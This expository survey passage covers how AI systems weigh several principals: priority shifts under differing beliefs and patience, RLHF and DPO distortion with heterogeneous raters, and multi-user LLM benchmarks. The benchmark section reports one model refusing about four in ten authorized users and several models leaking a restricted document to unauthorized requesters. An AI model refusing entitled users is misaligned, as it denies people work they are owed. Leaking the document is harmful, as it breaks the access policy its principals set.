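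Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, who give each other equal weight. Constantine values utility tomorrow at 0.5 times utility today, and Patience values it at 0.8 times. They can each have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. Taking 10 today gives a total of 20, and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they don't wait. If both dates are a day later, the earlier option is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the later one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when the next day comes, they face the original choice and take the 10.

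Neither principal would change plans in this way alone. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group differ at all in patience, every rule that respects unanimous preferences is either a dictatorship or time-inconsistent, so the problem isn't specific to adding up utilities. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that non-dictatorial voting over such plans gives intransitive results.

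Time consistency is a yes-or-no property, so it fails as soon as the discount factors differ, but the range of delayed rewards for which the couple would change their minds shrinks smoothly as the factors get closer. That range is about 14.6 to 15.4 with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and 15.381 to 15.385 with factors of 0.64 and 0.66. Its width is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the factors, so a nearly unanimous couple would hardly ever notice the inconsistency in choices like this one.

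Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016) that the theorem combines two requirements, time consistency and time invariance. A group is time-consistent if a plan that is best today remains best later. It is time-invariant if it evaluates the future the same way on every date. A single person with a constant discount rate meets both requirements. A group whose members differ in patience can meet either one, but it can meet both only if one member dictates its choices.

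To stay time-consistent, the group has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. After one day, Constantine's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, and Patience's rises to about 0.62. With these weights, waiting for the 15 is worth about 10.3, so the couple keep to their plan. After ten days, Patience has 99 percent of the weight. This is Critch and Russell's result with the discount factor in place of the probability of what the system observed.

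Two principals who differ in patience must therefore either keep their weights fixed and sometimes abandon their plans, or keep their plans and let almost all the weight move to the more patient one. A sole principal with a constant discount rate does not face this choice.

Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner would divide what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and they prefer time consistency when the same people are present throughout. They find it more realistic to assume that successive generations making decisions about an oil deposit will each apply their own weights. An organization whose staff turns over falls between the two cases,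 because a plan that was fair to its original members may bind people who never agreed to it.

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners favored the present more when rewards were immediate, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once, between fixed streams of payments. The results show that people treat near and distant delays differently when choosing for a group, but not that they would later have overturned their own plans.

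### Real horizons are finite

No system runs forever, so the limits matter only if real systems come close to them, and most won't when principals differ in patience. A difference of 4 percentage points takes 115 years to give Ben equal priority, and even a difference of 15 points takes about 31 years. The effect is important for climate policy or a permanent endowment, but a designer of an office assistant can ignore it. The effect may not last, however. Weitzman notes that if interest rates tend to drift back very slowly toward an average, the lowest rate may dominate for centuries but not for millennia.

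Differences in belief can matter much sooner, because their effect depends on the number of observations rather than years. After a conversation with 20 observations at δ = 0.05, Ben's priority is still only about 1.5 percent. A system that makes 1,000 observations a day would bring him to equal priority in about 23 days, even at δ = 0.005. These observations don't have to be relevant to the task.

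A person's low priority can become high after a single observation, without a long horizon, if the observation surprises the other person much more. Suppose Ana gives a power failure a probability of 0.001 and Ben gives it 0.1. If the power fails, Ben's priority rises at once from 1 percent to about 50 percent. If Ana had considered the failure impossible, her priority would fall to zero and stay there.

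### Principals who learn

In the coin example, neither person learns anything. Ana began with no doubt about the coin's bias, so after 1,000 tosses she still believes that the probability of heads is 0.45, though a reasonable person would have changed her mind long before that. Critch and Russell's principals do learn, in that each updates on the evidence as their initial beliefs prescribe.

Suppose instead that both are unsure of the bias. Let q be the probability of heads. Ana starts with a density of 2(1 − q), which favors low values of q, and Ben starts with 2q. Ana therefore gives the first toss a 1/3 chance of being heads, and Ben gives it 2/3. After h heads and k tails, the tosses have multiplied the ratio of Ben's priority to Ana's by exactly (h + 1)/(k + 1). If the true probability of heads is 0.55, this factor approaches 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and Ben's priority settles at about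 1.2 percent.

So learning can remove the problem, even when the initial disagreement is large. The priorities stop moving because Ana's and Ben's predictions converge quickly enough. If Ben knew the bias from the start and Ana had to learn it, initially believing all values equally likely, his priority relative to hers would still grow without limit. But if heads came up at the expected rate, he would need about 15,000 tosses to reach equal priority, instead of 230. This fits Blume and Easley's finding that markets favor people who learn by Bayes' rule and haven't ruled out the truth, and among them, those with fewer possibilities to learn about.

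*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that learning is fragile. A Bayesian whose initial beliefs exclude the correct model, or who misjudges how much weight to give prior beliefs and new evidence, almost surely vanishes relative to a trader who uses a simpler learning method with low regret. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) questions the common assumption that enough shared experience will eliminate disagreement. Yet lasting disagreement doesn't always shift priority, because only predictions affect priority, and two people can predict the same observations while disagreeing about what the evidence means.

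People may also learn from each other. Critch points out that if Ben has seen something Ana hasn't, his beliefs contain information she would want. She might give up some weight in exchange for it, instead of betting against him. The theorem applies only if the two still disagree after such exchanges.

### Principals who would rather not bet

Ana and Ben may never have agreed to settle bets through their heating system. If they keep their weights fixed, Ben's priority stays at 1 percent for every δ and every number of tosses, and the order of limits no longer matters. But they give up policies that both would prefer when they make the agreement. Alice and Bob each lost 7 units this way. For a single decision about a divisible good, with equal weights and δ = 0.05, the loss would be only about 0.005 units.

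Whether the bets make people better off is also debatable. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and expect a long run of tosses, each is confident of ending up with nearly all the priority, and they can't both be right. A policy that both prefer for incompatible reasons has a weaker claim to be an improvement than one they prefer for the same reason. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for comparing financial markets, including those that restrict trade, when people's beliefs differ.

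Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind work only if the principals remain willing to honor them after the bets are settled. At δ = 0.05, Ana's priority will typically have fallen from 99 percent to less than 1 percent after 500 tosses, giving her a strong reason to switch the system off if she can. Critch notes that the theorem leaves out the parties' fallback options and their incentives to misreport their beliefs. If Ana can still withdraw, the system has to keep giving her at least as much as she could get by leaving, which limits her losses.

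## What changes in learning from human feedback when the raters stop being alike?

The heating system always had a record of which reports came from Ana and which from Ben. Standard methods for training language models on human comparisons pool everyone's choices as if one person had made them. The people making the comparisons, called raters, aren't always principals themselves, but developers use their choices as evidence of what the system's principals want. If the raters are all alike, the pool amounts to one principal. This section mostly follows the route on which people's wishes move apart while everyone keeps the same weight.

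### One reward for everybody

The usual model of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of 0 gives 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 5 gives 99.3 percent. The curve is steep near zero and flat far from it, so the first unit of lead adds 23 percentage points and the fifth adds about 1. This curvature causes most of the trouble with mixed groups of raters.

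RLHF first finds the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. It then trains the model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. In theory, the best model under that penalty gives each answer its starting probability times e^(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. The trained model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each answer, and DPO adjusts the model until the implied rewards fit the comparisons.

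Both methods fit a single reward to each answer, regardless of which rater compared it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this reward the utility of a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If all raters share one reward function, the mythical user accurately represents each of them.

### The size of the error

Suppose half of the raters value answer 1 above answer 2 by 1 + s, and the other half by 1 − s. The average difference is 1 for every s. When s is 1, raters in the first group choose answer 1 in 88 percent of comparisons, and those in the second group are indifferent. The pooled rate is 69 percent. A single rater would choose answer 1 at that rate if the difference were only 0.80.

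| s | Comparisons that answer 1 wins | Fitted lead | True average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.998 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 55.1% | 0.20 | 1 |

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation that explains the pattern. If the leads have mean m and variance V across raters, the pooled win rate is about σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V, where σ″ measures the bend in the curve. Dividing the second term by the curve's slope gives a fitted lead of about

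m − ½(2σ(m) − 1)V,

which is 1 − 0.23s² in the example. Halving the disagreement cuts the error to about a quarter, so the fitted lead has a regular limit.

Answer 1 stays ahead in every row of the table. The answer with the higher average always stays ahead when the leads are spread symmetrically around their average, because it then wins more than half of the comparisons. A lopsided spread can reverse the order. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90 percent of raters prefer answer 2 by 0.5, while the other 10 percent find it offensive and prefer answer 1 by 10.5. Answer 1 is ahead by 0.6 on average, but answer 2 wins 56 percent of comparisons, and DPO ranks it first. If every rater's lead moves more than about a quarter of the way to the average, DPO ranks answer 1 first.

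### Which answers the raters compare

With more than two answers, DPO ranks each one by how often it beats the alternatives in the data. Shirali and colleagues show that this is a version of the Borda count, adapting an earlier result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. If raters are alike, the ranking follows their shared rewards no matter which answers they compare most often, but if they differ, it can depend on how the developer chose the comparisons.

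In another of their examples, there are two equally large types of rater. One gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so answer 2 should come first. It does if answer 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, but at 4 percent, answer 1 comes first. Answers 1 and 2 are nearly tied against each other, but answer 1 wins 57 percent of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins only 52 percent. A few more comparisons with answer 3 are therefore enough to put answer 1 first, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

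A larger network doesn't help either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1 add up to zero. In this example the sum differs from zero by 0.23, so no single set of rewards fits all three pairs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls its measure of this misfit triangle-curl. It is zero when the Bradley–Terry model holds, and under some further assumptions it sets a minimum error for networks of any size.

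Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different groups from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated the Borda ranking of the possible responses to each question. Changing how often each response appears in comparisons could change the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions, or 20 percent, and the top response in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability away from an even spread was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With even sampling, the Borda count put the third of four responses first, though no political group ranked it first. The fourth response, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward.

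The other 80 percent of rankings didn't depend on the sampling, so disagreement among real groups often leaves the order alone.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

With identical raters, enough comparisons will always show which of two answers has the higher reward, however small the difference. Shirali and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails with just two user types (groups that each share one reward function). If nobody records who made which comparison, no method can learn the ranking by average reward for every possible set of rewards.

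For example, suppose ten percent of raters prefer answer A by 1, and the rest prefer answer B by 0.103. A wins 73 percent of the minority's comparisons and 47 percent of the majority's, or exactly half of the total. On average, raters prefer A by 0.0075. If we swap A and B throughout, A still wins half of the comparisons, but raters prefer B on average. When each rater makes only one anonymous comparison, the two populations produce the same data, so adding more raters won't help tell them apart.

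The guarantee disappears as soon as raters differ, but the harm this can do shrinks quickly and smoothly to zero as their differences shrink. If the minority prefers A by only 0.1, a majority preference of 0.0111 for B again produces an even split. A's hidden lead is then about 0.000008, roughly 900 times smaller than before, although the preferences are only about ten times weaker.

One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs uses much stronger preferences. (Another uses a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem.) Multiplying some raters' rewards by 10,000 and surrounding each of these raters with 9,999 others who don't care leaves the average reward of every answer unchanged. But if everyone originally preferred A by 1, A's win rate falls from 73 percent to 50.005 percent. Larger multipliers bring it as close to 50 percent as one likes, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every population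 with that average. A designer can rule out this case by assuming a limit on how strongly anyone feels, as with Ben's illness, but this doesn't rule out the first example, in which nobody feels strongly.

### Discarding disagreements

Shirali and colleagues show that if the developer does know the types and has one rater of each type judge every pair of answers, DPO can learn the correct average from the pairs on which all types agree. On those pairs, the odds that everyone chooses answer 1 rather than answer 2 are e raised to the sum of the types' leads. If two types have leads of 2 and 0, both choose answer 1 in 44 percent of cases and both choose answer 2 in 6 percent. The logarithm of that ratio is 2, and dividing it by the number of types gives the true average of 1. But the method discards the half of the pairs on which the two types disagree.

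For more than three types, this waste is provably unavoidable with training objectives that depend on a pair of answers only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give them. Any such objective that reaches the best policy with enough data, whatever the types' rewards, has to ignore every comparison on which types disagree.

Near the limit this seems very wasteful. If four types all have leads close to 1, they will disagree by chance on about 71 percent of pairs, and that share hardly changes as the types become identical. But once the designer knows that they are identical, ordinary DPO is correct and uses every answer. The share of usable data therefore has a singular limit, but only if the designer requires an exact result. When the types are nearly identical, ordinary DPO uses all the data and makes only a tiny error. For types that differ more, Shirali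 and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type and relabeling the comparisons with the average of the models. This avoids the waste but requires more training and storage.

They tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using a public set of chatbot conversations. Three simulated types of rater preferred long, short and medium-length text, respectively. In the ordinary version, a randomly chosen type labeled each pair of answers. In the other, they repeatedly drew labels from all three types until the labels agreed, which kept every pair but used many more labels. They then measured how often the resulting model ranked two answers in the same order as the average reward did.

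| Method | Ordinary training | Training on agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both methods improved by 4.3 points. DPO still ranked 28 percent of pairs wrongly after the correction, so most of its errors in this experiment came from something other than the mixture of types.

### How much utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in utility rather than in rankings. Each rater's utility u runs from 0 to 1, and the rater prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means more consistent choices. They calculate each method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons.

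If everyone has the same utility function, the comparisons reveal it up to a constant. The method can then pick the best answer, so the distortion is 1. If utilities can vary, each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The ratio of the win-rate curve's slope at zero to its average slope between 0 and 1 is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. At β = 5, a very weak preference therefore moves the win rate about 2.53 times as much per unit of strength as a full-strength one.

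The proof exploits this difference with a population of two groups. A minority gets utility 1 from a special answer and 0 from all others. The majority gets 0 from the special answer and a small utility ε from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair of answers ties. The special answer then can't be identified from the data, so when there are many answers, a method will almost always choose an ordinary one. The table shows the result at β = 5.

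| ε | Size of minority | Average utility of special answer | Average utility of ordinary answer | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.48 | 0.119 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.0247 | 0.0098 | 2.53 | 0.0150 |
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 2.53 | 0.0015 |

From the second row to the third, the minority and the absolute loss both shrink about tenfold, but the ratio stays at 2.53. At ε = 0 there is no minority, no answer benefits anyone, and the ratio is 0/0. Distortion therefore looks singular here and the absolute loss looks regular, as we would expect from a ratio and a difference.

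The ratio stays high because the majority's stake shrinks along with the minority. Suppose instead that ε stays at 0.01 and only the minority shrinks. Once the minority falls below 2.5 percent, ordinary answers win more than half of their comparisons with the special one. Below about 1 percent, the ordinary answers are also better on average, so a method that follows the comparisons loses nothing.

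The ratio approaches 1 as people's utilities converge on a shared utility function. Suppose everyone's utilities lie within δ of that function. If one answer is worse than another by more than 4δ on average, it is worse for every rater, so it can't have the highest Borda score. RLHF with unlimited data and no penalty therefore loses at most 4δ in average utility. If the best answer has an average utility of 0.8 and δ is 0.01, the ratio is at most 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05.

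A different limit, as β falls to zero, is singular. The bound approaches 1 in this limit because the curve is nearly straight over a short range, so with unlimited data even very noisy choices reveal the average utilities almost perfectly. But at β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and no method can do better than guessing.

### When the model cannot move far

RLHF's distortion can be much worse than the unavoidable factor. Gölz and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how far training may move the model, the distortion is at least about β for large β and at most on the order of β². With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

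Their example has an answer a, an answer b and a very large number of answers of a third kind, c. The majority gets utility 1 from c, 1/β from a and 0 from b. A tiny minority gets 1 from b and 0 from the rest. The starting model almost never produces c, and the limit on training keeps it that way, so the practical choice is between a and b. But nearly all the comparisons are against c. The majority almost always picks c over both a and b, so its mild preference for a hardly shows in the data. The fitted reward ends up higher for b than for a because the minority's preference for b is still visible.

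At β = 10, the minority is 0.045 percent of the population. RLHF gives almost everyone b, which is worth 0.00045 on average. It could have given them a, which is worth 0.1, or about 220 times as much, so nearly all the available value is lost. If the minority keeps shrinking, a moves ahead of b, but only once the minority is below about 0.02 percent. The limit as the minority's weight goes to zero is regular, but a designer who ignored a minority of one in 2,000 would be badly wrong.

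In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model produces. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion on the order of β, the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the worst case by having raters compare answers from the model about to be trained. Another option is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the unavoidable factor exactly, regardless of which pairs the raters compare or how tight the limit on training is.

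### Asking the same person twice

These impossibility results mostly assume that the developer can't tell which comparisons came from the same person. Recording even two comparisons per person helps. In the earlier example of two groups with leads of 2 and 0, the pooled win rate is 69 percent. If every rater had that same probability of choosing answer 1 and judged the pair twice, independently, both judgments would favor answer 1 in 47.7 percent of cases. With the two groups, the figure is 51.3 percent. The difference of 3.6 points is the variance of the win probability across raters.

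Shirali and colleagues use this excess to estimate V and add the missing variance term to DPO. In the example, the true lead is 1, and the correction raises the fitted lead from 0.80 to about 1.01. They also prove that a very wide class of estimators can't find V from anonymous data, however much there is.

Asking people the same question more than once also helps explain why they disagree. An even split may mean that people have lasting differences, that each of them wavers, or that many see no difference but had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices can't separate these cases. Repeated answers from the same person reveal lasting differences, and an option to abstain reveals forced choices.

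Recovering the exact order of average utilities can take more than two judgments per rater. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), each rater judges the same pair d times. If a rater chooses answer 1 with probability p, the d judgments give information only about p, p², …, p^d. The rater's lead is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which no finite sum of such powers matches exactly. Two populations can therefore have the same averages for all d powers and still have opposite rankings. But the largest gap in average utility that these averages can miss shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap the method has to detect. At β = 1, the paper bounds the bias of two of the methods at 0.022 after 10 repeats and 0.0005 after 20.

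Aiyer and Shao also simulated the change from identical raters to different ones by ranking five models whose average utilities stayed fixed while individual preferences moved apart. A simple method, which estimates each rater's lead within its possible range and averages the results, could need many more repeats as the raters diverged. Three better methods were robust to the change. One of them draws the number of repeats at random, and it averaged between 1 and 2.24 repeats in a related simulation.

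Existing data may not contain even a few comparisons from each rater. Aiyer and Shao cite a 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. Extra comparisons also help only if the method uses the information that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each rater makes, their lower bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that rarely picks an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

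### Offering three answers

Developers can also learn more from a single question by offering a third answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers raters who each make one choice. If half want longer answers and half want shorter ones with equal strength, raters split evenly on every pair of answers, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

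If raters choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, and each step up in length raises the reward by 2 for half of them and lowers it by 2 for the other half, only 12 percent would choose the medium answer, compared with 33 percent if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, under mild conditions, one choice among three answers from each rater is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the features of the answers vary enough.

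Identification still becomes harder as raters become more alike. If each step in length changes the reward by only 0.1, the medium answer's share is 33.2 percent instead of 33.3. A developer would need several hundred thousand raters to detect that difference, but a difference this small hardly matters for training.

### Training for a mixed population

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method that sorts raters into types without knowing the types in advance. It starts with several copies of the model. It estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each copy, trains each copy mostly on the raters who fit it best, and repeats these two steps. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) applied a similar idea to a dataset of Reddit summaries with rater identities. Grouping the raters and fitting a reward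 model to each group improved the models' win rate.

If the developer can't identify raters, assumptions about the population may help. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes an alternative for mixed populations. According to Aiyer and Shao, the paper assumes a form of symmetry in people's utilities. Symmetry also kept the order correct in the first table, and the offensive answer shows what can happen without it.

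A developer who wants a single model for everyone still has to combine the types. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, because adding 10 to all of Ben's rewards changes none of his choices. Shirali and colleagues therefore reject rules such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, since the added 10 could change which type is worst off. They show that, under weak conditions, if a rule combines the types' rewards separately for each answer and the constants don't affect its ranking, it must be a weighted sum. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret. A type's regret is its reward from the model trained for it alone minus its reward from the shared model, so the constant cancels.

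Both approaches infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. If Ana is careful and Ben often clicks the wrong button, her preferences will look stronger than his, and an equally weighted average will favor her. If Ana were the only rater, mistaking consistency for strength would only rescale the rewards and leave her ranking of the answers unchanged.

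## What do experiments with language models show when users are added?

A language model that reads messages from both Ana and Ben has no explicit weight for either of them, so no formula predicts what will change when Ben joins. Researchers have to measure the change by giving models tasks with several users and scoring the results.

### Three office tasks

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three tasks set in an imaginary company. In the first task, 2 to 10 employees of different rank send the model requests at once, and the higher-ranking person should win any conflict. For example, a chief executive wants work on a new product halted, while an engineer wants it to continue. In 304 scenarios the model only has to choose which requests to accept. In another 1,298 it has to carry them out, and a program checks its answers against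 simple constraints, such as a limit of 100 words.

The second task puts the model in charge of a restricted document and tells it who may see the document. Unauthorized people also ask for it, sometimes falsely claiming authorization. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized people who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized people who get what they asked for.

The third task is to schedule a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios, the participants state their availability at the start, and in the rest the model has to ask for some of it. The model succeeds if it picks a time that suits everyone who must attend.

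Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users in the second and third tasks. None of the tested models' interfaces had separate roles for different end users, so the messages reached the tested model as text from a single user, each labeled with a name.

Among the 19 models from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score. It scored 97 out of 100 for choosing which requests to accept, on a measure that penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, and it met 93 percent of the constraints. But it served only 74 percent of authorized people and scheduled only 65 percent of the meetings. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but served only 61 percent of authorized people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served 97.5 percent and had a privacy score of 77.

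These scores don't show how much performance drops when a second user is added, because every scenario has at least two users. Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the meeting from 2 to 20 people. Success fell and conversations took more turns as groups grew, but this range also leaves out the step from one person to two. That step would be hard to include, because a meeting of one person can take place whenever that person is free.

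### Removing speakers from the same scenarios

Yang and colleagues used matched controls that came closer to testing what happens when only one user remains. They removed speakers from existing scenarios and reran them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

In the scheduling task, having one organizer answer for everybody raised success by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models, whether or not the models had to ask for availability. The participants, their calendars and the list of required attendees stayed the same. GPT-5.2 went from 63 to 94 percent when it had everyone's availability from the start, and from 57 to 78 percent when it had to ask.

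Both versions have the same calendar conflicts, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer wishes to reconcile. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate people. But part of the gain may come from the simulation. In the group version, a language model negotiates for each participant, while in the one-speaker version the organizer answers only from the calendars. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator of the participants lowered success in the group version by 3 to 28 points across the three models tested, so changing the simulator can matter almost as much as changing to one speaker.

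This control also goes from the whole group to one speaker in a single step, so we can't tell whether the loss builds up with each added speaker or appears all at once with the second. Letting two organizers each answer for half of the participants would help show which.

The first task has two controls. In each of 187 scenarios without conflict, the researchers picked one user and gave the models only that user's request. In 368 scenarios with conflict, they gave the models the highest-ranking users' requests one at a time. The table shows the percentage of constraints that each model met.

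| Model | No conflict, all users | No conflict, one user | Conflict, all users | Conflict, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

When users' requests didn't conflict, all four models did slightly worse working for one user than for several, by margins small enough to be chance. Several people with compatible requests were no harder to serve than one, as we would expect if the limit is regular. When requests did conflict, isolating the top user raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about 6 points and Qwen3-30B's by 11, made no difference to GPT-5.2's, and lowered Claude's by 7.

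With all users present, every model scored 9 to 18 points lower in the scenarios with conflict than in those without. But when the models see one user's request at a time, the gap is still 21 points for Claude and 9 for GPT-5.2, so for these two models the lower scores are mostly due to harder requests in the conflict scenarios. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap shrinks from 17.6 points to 5.5 once the other users are gone, and for Qwen3-30B it disappears. Conflict itself therefore seems to have hurt the two weaker models and done little or no harm to the two stronger ones. The comparison is rough, because users were chosen differently in the two controls. Still, since the stronger models largely avoid this harm, it is unlikely to be an inevitable result of having a second principal.

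Yang and colleagues also tried keeping all the highest-ranking users' requests together and deleting everyone else's. GPT-4o-mini gained 15 points, but Qwen3-30B lost 5, which is within the margin of error. They suggest that a deleted request can contain context the model needs.

The single-user version of the access-control task keeps only one speaker, who might or might not have permission to see the document.

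| Model | Privacy, others present | Privacy, alone | Utility, others present | Utility, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

All four models served authorized people better when nobody else was present. Without others present, privacy scores rose by 11 points for Claude but fell for the other three models, including by 32 points for GPT-5.2. With others present, GPT-5.2 never leaked the document, but it refused four in ten of the people entitled to see it. Alone with one person, it served almost everyone entitled to the document, but also about a third of the people it should have refused. Yang and colleagues think that the presence of legitimate users helps some models follow the policy.

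The effect of conversation length also depends on the model. Claude's privacy score dropped by 20 points between its first reply and its last when others were present, and by 7 when it was alone with the same attacker. GPT-5.2's score dropped only when it was alone with the attacker.

This control varies the number of speakers, not the number of principals. In both versions, whoever set the access policy is a principal and someone trying to steal the document is not.

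### Speakers, conflict and length

Adding a user usually adds another speaker, another possible conflict and more text. Most experiments change at least two of these together.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models one at a time on planning trips for simulated groups of two to six. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, learned 76 percent of the travelers' preferences in groups of two and 57 percent in groups of six. Fairness, measured as the least satisfied traveler's utility divided by the most satisfied traveler's, fell from about 75 percent to about 35 percent across all models. But larger groups also tended to take longer trips to more cities, so group size may not be the only cause of these declines.

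The fairness score would fall as travelers were added even if nothing else changed. Suppose each traveler's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the group. The expected ratio of the lowest utility to the highest is then 1/n for n travelers, or 50 percent for two and 17 percent for six. For one traveler it is 100 percent by definition. So the fall doesn't show that travelers in larger groups are worse off on average.

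Single-traveler benchmarks can't supply the missing data point for one user either, because they set different tasks and check different things. Cheng and colleagues cite pass rates above 97 percent on an older single-traveler benchmark, while no model produced valid plans for more than 12 percent of their own tasks. Many of the invalid plans left out transport within a city, which has little to do with the number of travelers.

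In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) had three separate language model agents negotiate a sightseeing trip among themselves, without a shared assistant. Kikuta varied how much the agents' preferences conflicted but kept the number of agents at three.

| Preferences | Average satisfaction (out of 10) | Participants scoring 4 or lower | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 8.93 | 0.7% | 10.3 |
| Mixed | 8.39 | 1.3% | 12.1 |
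| Conflicting | 7.13 | 11.3% | 25.9 |

Moderate conflict did little harm, as one would expect if the harm decreases gradually as participants' wishes converge. However, three levels of conflict are too few to show the shape of the relationship. Some of the loss was unavoidable because the conflicting preferences required at least one participant to compromise. The discussions also grew longer as conflict increased, so conflict was not the only variable that changed.

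In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of conflict within a single message. They gave models programming tasks with style instructions, each tagged with a priority. The easiest version had 6 priority levels and no conflicts, and the hardest had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. The number of instructions the model had to obey stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between the two versions, depending on the model, but the total number of instructions also rose.

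Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied the number of conflicts while holding length fixed. They measured how often a model followed one of the conflicting options, whether or not it was the right one. Going from one conflict to three among eight instructions lowered this rate by 1 to 9 percentage points in three model families, but none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Going from two instructions to twelve, with one conflict in each case, lowered the rate by 18 points in one family and had no clear effect in the other two. The margins of error are wide because the test used only ten sets of instructions.

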